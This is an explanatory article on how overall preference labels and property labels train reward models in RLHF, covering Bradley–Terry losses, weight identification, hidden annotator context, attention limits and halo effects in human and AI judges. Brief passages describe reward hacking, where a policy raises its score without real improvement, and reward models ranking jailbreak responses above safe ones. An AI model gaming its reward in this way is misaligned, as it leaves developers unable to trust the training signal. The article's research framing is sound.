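# Fine-grained property labels and overall preference labels in AI training

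## Overall preference labels, property labels and how each trains a model

Developers first train a language model such as ChatGPT to predict text, using a very large body of writing. They then adjust it by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people judge sample responses and further training makes the kind of response they favoured more likely. In the most common version, a person compares two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. This record is an *overall preference label*. It may come in degrees ("slightly better", "much better"), but it doesn't include a reason. People can instead judge one nameable feature of a response at a time, such as its accuracy, relevance, length or tone. Such a feature is a *property*, and a judgement of it is a *property label*.

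The difference between property labels and overall preference labels matters to anyone who wants to know why a model flatters its users, make its responses shorter without making them less accurate, or check from outside what the developer rewarded. It is hard to say whether property labels help with these tasks, even though they seem well suited to them, because both kinds of label affect responses only after several stages of training.

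In an invented example, a user asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and what that means for cooking pasta. Response A says in two correct sentences that water does boil at a lower temperature there, because the air pressure is lower, and that pasta therefore takes longer to cook. Response B compliments the question, gives the same correct reason, falsely concludes that pasta cooks faster, and adds a tip about salting the water.

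### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose the annotator picks A. The developer first uses this judgement, along with many others, to train a *reward model*, a second network that scores new responses without further human help. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the model tries out, which is far more than people could judge. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built their reward model from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number, r.

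The annotator gave a choice and no number, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Chess ratings work in much the same way, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*: the gap in Elo points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. Training then adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become probable, by minimising

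loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so the formula gives a 0.69 probability of choosing A and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31, the loss would be 1.17, and the correction to the network would be more than twice as strong. Both corrections raise r(A) relative to r(B), without any reference to pasta, pressure or politeness. The network learns to rely on whatever text features separate winners from losers over thousands of pairs.

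This loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, and the amount added could differ from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2*, which introduces a dataset of property ratings from the chip maker Nvidia. The loss can also be used with rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how annotators for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

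The last stage trains the *policy*, the language model that writes the responses. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the policy's probabilities towards responses with high scores. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

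Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy, π₀ is the same model before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, the value in their main runs, a response that scores 1.2 and is twenty times as likely under π as under π₀ gets a reward of 1.05. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. On less familiar text, the scores may be wrong, and training on wrong scores leads to *reward hacking*, where the score rises without an improvement in the quality it was meant to measure.

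### Labelling the same pair by property

Now the annotator judges the two responses on correctness alone. Four formats are in common use.

| Format | Question to the annotator | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | How correct is it, from 0 to 4? | 4 | 1 |
| Yes or no | Does it contain a false statement? | No | Yes |
| Comparison on one property | Which is more truthful? | More truthful | Less truthful |
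| Marked span | Where is the error? | No mark | "pasta cooks faster" |

In HelpSteer2, at least three annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model has one output per property, and training minimises the squared difference between each output and its rating. For example, if the model predicts 3.2 for a response's correctness and the annotators gave 4, the error is 0.64. Training doesn't require a second response for comparison, and scores on different prompts share a scale.

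Ouyang and colleagues collected yes-or-no labels for faults in a response, such as making things up, failing to follow the instruction or giving harmful advice. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators per pair state which response is more helpful, which is more truthful, which is more harmless and which they prefer overall. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) codes each of these comparisons as 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1, where 0 is a tie. The Bradley–Terry loss works unchanged on such data when applied to each property separately. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had annotators mark spans of text and assign each one to an error category, such as irrelevance or factual error.

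A policy trained by reinforcement learning still needs one number to maximise, so the developer combines the property scores, usually as a weighted sum. The *weights* determine how much each property counts. Wang and colleagues published theirs:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Complexity and verbosity have zero weight. If A gets 3, 4 and 4 on the remaining properties and B gets 2, 1 and 4, the totals are 6.95 and 3.90. Correctness accounts for 2.40 of the 3.05 gap, and helpfulness for 0.65. A single r can't be broken down this way. A developer who wanted shorter responses could also give verbosity a negative weight without collecting new labels.

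Choosing the weights can still involve overall preferences, however. Wang and colleagues used the weights that best separated chosen from rejected responses in RewardBench, a public test set of such pairs, so the last step relied on overall preferences. Helpfulness ratings are also close to overall labels. *HelpSteer* (2023), which introduced the predecessor dataset, refers to the property as "overall helpfulness".

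With marked spans, the sum can vary along the response. Wu and colleagues train one reward model for each error category, and each model's score arrives at the end of the segment it covers. Leaving aside the drift penalty, the reward at position t in the text is

r(t) = Σ w(k) × R(k, segment ending at t)

with k running over the categories. The sentence about faster pasta would thus lower the reward at its own full stop, while the correct sentence before it would keep its reward.

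Property scores can also be part of the policy's input. In SteerLM, the method for which Nvidia collected these ratings, the policy learns from responses tagged with their property scores. After training, it receives the desired scores, such as correctness 4 and verbosity 2, along with the prompt.

### Three meanings of "fine-grained"

Researchers call labels "fine-grained" in several unrelated senses. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, treat them as separate dimensions:

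- what the annotator judges: a whole response, or one feature of it ("content level");
- which part the judgement covers: a word, a sentence, a full response, or the model's behaviour at large ("temporal granularity", since their framework also covers robots);
- how many steps the scale has: two, several, or a continuum ("choice set size").

A label can be fine in one of these respects and coarse in the others. A thumbs-up on each sentence is precise about place and silent about properties. A yes-or-no label for made-up facts has the crudest possible scale and covers the whole response, yet it does name a property. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) went back to the HelpSteer2 pairs and published overall preferences in six steps, from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other, with no option for a tie. The loss can take such degrees into account.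 One variant subtracts a margin m from the score difference, with m = 3 for "much better". On the pasta pair, where the scores differ by 0.8, that lifts the loss from 0.37 to 2.31, and it stays high until the scores are well over three points apart. The reward model then learns how strongly people preferred A. It learns nothing about why, except from the text itself. (The annotators also wrote down their reasons, but as free text, outside this loss.)

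The method of Wu and colleagues uses separate labels for different parts of a text and for different properties, so any benefit from it could come from either kind of detail. The property the annotator judges matters more than the location of the label for explaining or steering a model by its properties.

### What would count as evidence

*Explainability* is how accurately people can identify which properties produced a score or a behaviour. In the pasta pair, the weighted sum indicates that B lost mainly on correctness. But a neural network produces the correctness score, and it might be responding to the chatty opening rather than the error. Good evidence therefore comes from correcting only the false sentence and checking whether the correctness score rises. The next test is to restore the error, delete the compliment, and check whether the score stays the same. People finding an explanation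 clear is much weaker evidence. Metz and colleagues note that an accurate description of a model usually has to be simplified before people can follow it, which makes it less accurate.

*Steerability* is how well someone can change one property of a model's output on request without changing others. A test needs a request, a measurement of the target property before and after, and measurements of the properties that should not change. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), for instance, rescales HelpSteer2's ratings to a 0–1 scale, uses them as targets and evaluates how well models can move towards them. The measurements should not come only from the reward model that trained the policy, because reward hacking can raise that model's scores while readers notice no change.

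*Transparency* is how far outsiders can see and check what a developer trained a model to prefer. The evidence is what the developer has released: the labels, the instructions to annotators, the weights and ideally the reward model, so that others can run the interventions just described. Wang and colleagues complain that the developers of Llama 2 disclosed only that they had used over a million binary comparisons. Outsiders can at least look for patterns in a public set of overall labels, whereas property labels that a company keeps private don't help them.

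### How single comparisons became the default

According to *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), programs learned from human feedback in the form of structured advice in the 1990s and numerical rewards in the 2000s. Comparisons came later. They are easier for people to give but harder for an algorithm to use.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues combined human preference comparisons with deep neural networks. They wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good performance but cannot demonstrate it or define it with a formula, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. The researchers had found that comparisons were easier for people than absolute scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning. *Fine-Tuning Language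 Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the language model GPT-2, with annotators choosing the best of four texts. The researchers report in a footnote that they had tried asking for absolute scores, but people struggled to give consistent ones.

Annotators can weigh individual properties even when they give only an overall preference label. The instructions that Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 told annotators to consider a summary's essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, roughly in that order of importance, but added that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Annotators were expected to learn the balance through practice, and the reward model was trained only on their overall preferences. The team also collected separate ratings of coverage, accuracy and coherence on a seven-point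 scale, which they used to evaluate finished models. For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues likewise used overall rankings for training and yes-or-no property labels for evaluation. They prioritized helpfulness in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) make a reasonable case for asking raters broad questions instead of naming properties. They argue that broad questions can pick up "unknown unknowns", behaviours that matter to people but that no researcher thought to list, and recommend them where developers cannot reliably specify what a task requires. They acknowledge that such questions lose information about why people prefer one output, and may lead raters to take shortcuts such as judging by length. They also report that the literature was already moving from general "goodness"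 or "quality" towards named traits, and they encourage explicit choices for the sake of transparency.

Other researchers had more practical motives. Wu and colleagues were working with long responses that were hard to compare overall because they mixed several kinds of error. Wang and colleagues worried that a reward model trained only on overall preferences would reward length rather than quality, and hoped that adding a separate verbosity rating would help separate the two.

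Language models have since taken over some of the labelling. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) prompts a model to judge summaries using definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage that closely match those Stiennon and colleagues wrote for human raters. Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of written requirements that a language model checks one by one. Overall labels are still in use. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators judged each pair, and those comparing code were told to consider its comments and coding style. The overall preference for each pair is a single whole number.

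## Theory: what an overall preference can and cannot reveal

Suppose an annotator prefers response A to response B, and A scores one point higher on accuracy and two points higher on length. The annotator may have cared about accuracy, length, or some mixture of the two. When several explanations fit the data equally well, the data can't show which is right. This is called an *identification problem*.

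To see how far the explanations can differ, assume that the score is a weighted sum of the two properties. The gap between A and B is then

gap = w(accuracy) × 1 + w(length) × 2

and the Bradley–Terry formula turns it into a probability. The table applies four sets of weights to this pair, and then to a new pair in which the first response is again one point more accurate but two points shorter.

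| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Gap, observed pair | Probability | Gap, new pair | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.73 | 5 | 0.99 |

All four sets of weights fit the observed choice equally well, as do any others for which w(accuracy) + 2 × w(length) = 1. Their predictions for the new pair range from 0.27 to 0.99. The last row describes an annotator who dislikes length but cares enough about accuracy to prefer the longer response anyway.

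### When more comparisons help

More comparisons reveal the individual weights only if the difference in one property can't be calculated from the difference in the other. If responses always gain two points of length for each point of accuracy, a million pairs give a very precise estimate of w(accuracy) + 2 × w(length) but no estimate of either weight alone. Adding pairs in which one response is a point more accurate but two points shorter makes it possible to estimate both weights, because those pairs give an estimate of w(accuracy) − 2 × w(length).

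Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the general formula. For a linear score, the information that a set of comparisons holds about the weights is the matrix

I = Σ p(1 − p) δδᵀ

where δ lists the property differences in one pair and p is the probability of the choice. The inverse of this matrix approximates the variance of the estimated weights. With 200 pairs of the (+1, +2) kind, the matrix has no inverse and the weights have no unique estimate. With 100 of that kind and 100 of the (+1, −2) kind, the standard errors are about 0.16 for accuracy and 0.08 for length, which is easily enough to tell weights of (1, 0) from (0, 0.5).

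Most data lie between these extremes. If the differences in two properties have a correlation of ρ, reaching the same precision takes roughly 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many comparisons as it would if they were uncorrelated. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.943 between the correctness and helpfulness ratings of responses. If the differences were that closely correlated, separating the two properties would take about nine times as many comparisons. Verbosity and helpfulness have a correlation of only 0.06, so separating them should take almost no extra comparisons.

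A real reward model works with far more than two properties. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that two options may differ in thousands of ways, and that the Bradley–Terry model treats all of them as equally plausible reasons for the choice. People find some reasons more plausible than others. When they see a student pick Brown over Penn State, they assume that small classes mattered, not that Brown comes first in the alphabet. The text encoder in the paper's experiments describes each response with 4,096 numbers, so fewer than 4,096 comparisons can't determine the weights, even in principle. The paper therefore fits preferences on a small set of properties named in words.

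Testing the reward model on new comparisons often fails to expose a wrong explanation, because the new pairs usually have the same correlations. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes how a learned reward can predict unseen comparisons almost perfectly from features that merely accompany the ones people care about, yet lead to poor behaviour when a policy optimises it. The policy can break the correlation, because weights of (0, 0.5) push it towards long responses whether or not they are accurate. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) stresses that the underlying factors need to overlap in the data, meaning that they occur in many combinations. It adds that this is hard to control in practice and that the problem extends well beyond familiar examples such as length and formatting.

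### What property labels add and leave open

Property labels show how two responses differ on each property, for example that A was one point more accurate and two points longer, so the developer doesn't have to infer this from the text. The developer can check whether accuracy and length usually rise together and look for pairs in which they don't. The labels also reduce the number of unknown weights from thousands to a handful.

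Property labels don't supply the weights. An annotator who gives A a 4 for accuracy and B a 3 hasn't indicated how much extra length would cancel out that one-point difference. The developer can estimate the weights from overall preferences, which brings back the identification problem on a smaller scale, or choose them. Chosen weights don't need to be identified, because they represent what the developer wants rather than what annotators valued. They are also exact, and the developer can publish them.

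A property missing from the list can make the explanation wrong without making the predictions worse. Suppose annotators care only about length, with a true weight of 0 on accuracy and 0.5 on length. In every pair, one response scores 1 point higher on accuracy and 2 points higher on length, but the developer has labels only for accuracy. The best-fitting weight on accuracy is then 1. The fitted model predicts each choice exactly as well as the true weights do, but its explanation, that annotators preferred a response for its accuracy, is wrong every time.

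These examples also assume that a property is worth the same amount in every response, which is often false. Extra detail improves a correct answer but can make a wrong one more misleading. Suppose each point of detail adds 1 to the score of a correct response and subtracts 1 from the score of a wrong one. If the data contain equal numbers of both, a linear model gives detail a weight of zero, even though detail affected every choice. A developer can add a term for the combination of detail and correctness, but must then estimate another weight.

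Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe preferences that no formula for scoring single responses can represent. For example, someone may want a system to avoid harming protected groups disproportionately, so the right decision in one case depends on the decisions in others. Flanigan and Si show that comparisons within single cases can't detect the most strongly interdependent priorities, even if the analyst knows they might exist. Wanting a chatbot to be equally critical of two political parties is one such priority, and rating each response for fairness wouldn't fully capture it either.

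They also doubt that people always have a preference to report. Someone who must choose between saving a thousand strangers and saving their own mother may have no settled answer, and a forced choice hides the conflict. In the simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

### Judging one criterion at a time

Annotators, or language-model judges, can also compare two responses on a single criterion. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, train a model to write stories by comparing its drafts on one criterion after another, and offer an argument for keeping the criteria separate. If an overall judgement gives a criterion the weight α, and two drafts differ by Δ on it, then

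overall gap = α × Δ + Z

where Z is the weighted sum of the gaps on all the other criteria. Z can reinforce the gap on the chosen criterion, cancel it or reverse it.

Take four equally weighted criteria (originality, coherence, style and following the prompt) and a first draft that is 2 points more original than the second. A judge who compares originality alone prefers the first draft with probability σ(2) = 0.88. In an overall comparison, originality contributes only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the result depends on the rest:

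| Sum of the other three gaps | Z | Overall gap | Probability that the first draft wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −4 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the more original draft usually loses, so training on this pair would tend to make such drafts less likely.

Motwani and colleagues also calculate how much information about Δ an overall comparison carries, relative to a comparison on the criterion itself. When both choices are close to 50–50, the ratio is α². That is 1/16 for four equal criteria, and would be 1/169 if the thirteen in their story-writing rubric were equal. These ratios overstate what a learner gets from an overall comparison, because the calculation treats Z as known, whereas a learner sees only the final choice.

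The practical advantage is smaller than these ratios suggest. Judging four criteria separately takes four comparisons per pair of drafts. Four overall comparisons carry 4/16 as much information about originality as one comparison on originality, so the advantage is fourfold for the same number of comparisons. It also applies only to estimating gaps on individual criteria, which helps explain why a draft won. If the developer knows the weights and wants to estimate the overall gap to find out which draft is better, four overall comparisons are as precise as four separate ones by the same formulas.

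Motwani and colleagues call their analysis informal. It assumes a linear score with no negative weights and judges who are as sensitive to a gap in originality as to an equally large overall gap. If judges were half as sensitive when judging originality alone, each of those comparisons would carry a quarter of the information, and the fourfold advantage would disappear.

### Scores from different prompts

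Since the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, Wang and colleagues treat a reward r as equivalent to any other of the form

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

where f can be any function of the prompt x. No number of comparisons within prompts can favour one version over the other.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a medical question 4 and 2, and two poems 9 and 8. An equivalent model could score the medical answers 10 and 8, so that the better one outscores both poems. An auditor therefore can't conclude from the original scores that the model favours poetry. A developer who discards every response that scores below 5 would discard both medical answers for a reason unrelated to annotators' choices.

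The constant matters less when a policy chooses between responses to the same prompt, because it cancels out. Some algorithms, including the one Motwani and colleagues use, also subtract the average score for each prompt. Wang and colleagues still see a difficulty, because the training loss doesn't account for offsets that vary between prompts. In practice f won't be completely arbitrary, because one network scores all the prompts, but annotators' choices don't directly constrain it. *ResponseRank* adds that scores can be meaningfully compared only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

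This argument supports property labels only when they are ratings rather than comparisons. A rating of overall quality would also avoid the problem, provided that annotators use the scale consistently. Asking annotators which response is more truthful leaves the same constant undetermined as asking which is better overall.

### Annotators who differ in unrecorded ways

Datasets usually pool the choices of many people who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which objective they had in mind. The paper proves that when hidden context is present, standard preference learning ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders options by their average probability of beating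 the others.

In an invented example, 60% of annotators care about accuracy and rank three responses A, B, C. The other 40% care about friendliness and rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with probability 0.6, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A with probability 0.4 and always beats C, so its average win rate is 0.7. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most annotators prefer A to either alternative. Without C in the data, A would come first, so the order of A and B depends on a response that everyone ranks below B.

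Borda counts can also give too little weight to strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain 20 units, the average gain is 3.2 units, yet the reward model learns to leave the grants out. Fitting a model to numerical ratings of benefit by least squares would recover the average instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this is always better, because it could cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

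The theorem assumes unlimited data, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the model is flexible enough to give each response any score. Many language-model datasets contain only two responses per prompt, so a real reward model will tend toward the Borda count ranking but may not match it exactly. The Borda count ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without such a condition, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

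Pairwise comparisons also can't show which preferences go together. Suppose responses A, B and C each win half the time against each of the others. If A and B are near-copies, C should win about half of all three-way choices, but if the three appeal to unrelated tastes, C should win a third. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in a standard statistical model of varying preferences, pairwise comparisons can't reveal these correlations, so it uses best-of-three choices instead.

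Sometimes the hidden context is which property the annotators were judging. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators judged half the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness, but a reward model trained on the combined data isn't given the objective for each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful response. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on the combined data. However, the harmlessness model was at about chance in judging the helpfulness of ordinary responses, picking the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the combined model.

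If the dataset records which property each label refers to, a developer can train two reward models and decide how to combine them. For data without that record, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. Using the low end of the range reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%.

### The case for overall labels

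The best theoretical argument for overall labels is that they can capture properties nobody thought to list, which is the argument Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues make for broad questions. Suppose some responses talk down to the user. If the developer scores only accuracy and length, the policy can become more condescending without lowering either score. An annotator who gives an overall preference can mark such a response down even if they can't name the problem.

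Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models an optimiser whose objective increases with only some of the attributes people care about. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because the optimiser shifts resources to the attributes in its objective. The result depends on that trade-off, so training would drive condescension to an extreme only if politeness got in the way of accuracy or brevity. A penalty for drifting from the starting model would normally limit the damage.

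A reward model trained on overall labels can also learn interactions that a weighted sum misses, such as detail helping only when the answer is correct.

Annotators can only register what they notice, though. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

log-odds = default tendency + attention × difference in quality

Without any default tendency, a quality difference of 0.2 with attention at 1 gives log-odds of 0.2, and so does a difference of 4 with attention at 0.05. Both produce a 55–45 split, so Bradley–Terry training treats the two responses in each pair as nearly equal in quality. But the second pair might contain a fluent response with a serious error that is hard to spot. More labels of the same kind won't resolve this, because comparisons alone generally can't separate quality, attention and default tendencies.

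Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, three responses have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of scale, the best response beats each of the others 60% of the time, while the middle one beats the worst 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the fitted scores still rank the middle response first. Xing also analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses, and found cyclic patterns that no single score can represent and that go beyond sampling noise. Limited attention would explain these patterns, but so could differences in voters' tastes.

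Property labels may have an advantage here, because asking whether a response contains a false statement directs attention to errors. According to Xing, a labelling procedure helps to the extent that it increases attention where it matters.

Even when annotators notice a property, the reward model may attribute their preference to something else. If condescending responses also tend to be long, it may learn to penalise length. Including every relevant attribute doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework to agents that care about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which optimising those agents' objectives can still be catastrophic.

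Developers can also use overall labels to check a list of properties. If the property scores leave a predictable part of people's overall preferences unexplained, either the list or the formula that combines the scores is incomplete. But a good fit doesn't prove the list is complete. When accuracy and length always rose together, accuracy alone predicted the choices as well as possible, even though annotators cared only about length.

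## Annotation studies: how people give overall and property judgements

Xing argues that asking about errors directs attention to them. If so, people who look for particular errors should notice problems that people giving an overall score miss. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo gave these two tasks to separate groups of crowdworkers in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). One group answered ten yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contained a factual error, contradicted itself or refused a reasonable request. The other group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The 900 responses were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets.

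Hosking and colleagues then fitted a lasso regression that predicts the overall score from the ten errors. Each weight is the expected drop in the score when that error is present, and lasso sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. Six errors kept nonzero weights. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual errors and misrepresenting the prompt, such as by changing what a news article said, had much smaller ones. The other four errors, including harmful content and poor grammar, were the rarest, so the experiment can't show whether annotators ignore them.

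Annotators found some errors harder to identify than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, which take effort to check.

### Assertive wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models answer cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked errors as before, and the researchers also checked a subset of 300 examples for each error type. The table shows the percentage of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found an error.

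| Tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresents prompt, crowdworkers | Misrepresents prompt, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Default | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The crowdworkers marked the most factual errors in the cautious responses, where the researchers found the fewest. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. In assertive responses, the crowdworkers marked errors at about an eleventh of the researchers' rate. A developer who used the crowdworkers' labels to reward accuracy would have favoured the tone in which the researchers found the most errors.

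The researchers acknowledge that their own judgements aren't strictly unbiased, but it would take a large bias to reverse the order of the three tones. The result is a serious problem for property labels because tone influenced the annotators' answers even though they had a specific question about facts and instructions to check them on Wikipedia or Google.

Overall scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive a third group of annotators found the responses. This correlation is harder to interpret because better responses may sound more confident.

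### The halo effect

In the pasta example, response B opens by complimenting the question. An annotator who finds this irritating may also mark B down for coherence, even though its sentences fit together well. This is the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences ratings of separate properties.

Hosking and colleagues found signs of it in their attention checks, which included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Such a response should fail on relevance, but its facts are no more likely to be wrong, and Hosking and colleagues had told annotators to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Annotators still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses, but not more repetition or refusals, which are easier to spot.

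Checking properties also changes the overall judgement. The group that marked errors gave an overall score afterwards, and these scores correlated more strongly with almost every error type than did scores from people who hadn't seen the list. If a developer uses overall labels to find out whether a list of properties is complete, but collects both kinds of label from the same people, the list will look more complete than it is.

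When property ratings mostly repeat an overall impression, they add little information. The squared correlation between two ratings is the share of variance in one that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report these correlations with helpfulness, along with the agreement between annotators on each property:

| Property | Correlation with helpfulness | Variance left unexplained | Agreement between annotators |
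|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.943 | 11% | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.498 | 75% | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.181 | 97% | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.060 | over 99% | 0.55 |

Correctness ratings therefore add little to helpfulness ratings. Verbosity ratings add a lot, though some of it is noise, given how often annotators disagreed. The agreement figures also overstate how much annotators agreed, because Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest ratings out of up to five and discarded about half of all annotations. Before these changes, agreement on coherence was only 0.17.

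A high correlation isn't proof of a halo, because correct answers really are more helpful. The agreement figures allow a rough check. Agreement on both correctness and helpfulness was about 0.79, so an average of three ratings has a reliability of about

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

If annotators' errors on the two properties were unrelated, the correlation couldn't exceed roughly this figure. The reported 0.943 is slightly higher, which suggests that the errors are correlated. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would an annotator who missed a false statement and then scored the response too high on both properties.

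Correlations also depend on the responses being rated. In the earlier HelpSteer data, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.635 with coherence and 0.853 with correctness. Wang and colleagues think correctness became more important in HelpSteer2 because almost all the newer responses were coherent.

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of generated images on six properties and overall. The overall rating correlated strongly with aesthetics, style, composition, anatomy and freedom from artifacts, but not with whether the image contained the requested objects, so an overall label would be a poor guide to whether a model had drawn what the user asked for. The same person rated each pair on all six properties and overall, so a halo effect could have raised the other five correlations.

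### Halo in language-model judges

Early results suggested that language-model judges barely distinguished between properties. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries on four properties, including coherence (how well the sentences work together) and consistency (whether the facts match the article). GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

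This is now a historical result from a 2023 model that wrote all four scores in one output, so each score could depend on the ones before it. In a related test, GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with experts on coherence was 0.400 when it scored coherence first and 0.368 when it scored coherence last.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, with human essay raters. Good writers tend to do well on every part of an essay, so Sunkavalli also calculated residual correlations, which leave out what a statistical model can predict from the essay's overall quality and the rater's strictness.

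| Study | Ratings | Humans | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stureborg and colleagues | Summaries, coherence and consistency | 0.315 | 0.979 |
| Sunkavalli | Brazilian essays, five competencies | 0.64 | 0.48 to 0.79 |
| Sunkavalli | English essays, first set, residual | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Sunkavalli | English essays, second set, residual | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.58 |

On both English sets, at least one of the two human raters showed as much halo as any judge, or more. Sunkavalli still considers the question open. An earlier comparison across different sets of essays had suggested that the judges showed more halo, and the same human raters' residual correlations were only 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed without the judges.

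Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, tested whether AI judges assess each property independently, without treating every correlation between property scores as a fault. They took texts with the same human score on one property and separated those whose other scores were similar from those whose other scores were very different. A judge that assesses the property independently should agree with humans equally well in both groups. On news summaries, GPT-5.4 mini's correlation with the human scores was on average 0.20 lower in the second group. Every model tested agreed less with humans in that group on some properties.

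Because their human annotators agreed with one another about equally well in both groups, Li and Chaturvedi think the annotators were less affected. Similar agreement would rule out a halo that varies from person to person, but not one that all the annotators share.

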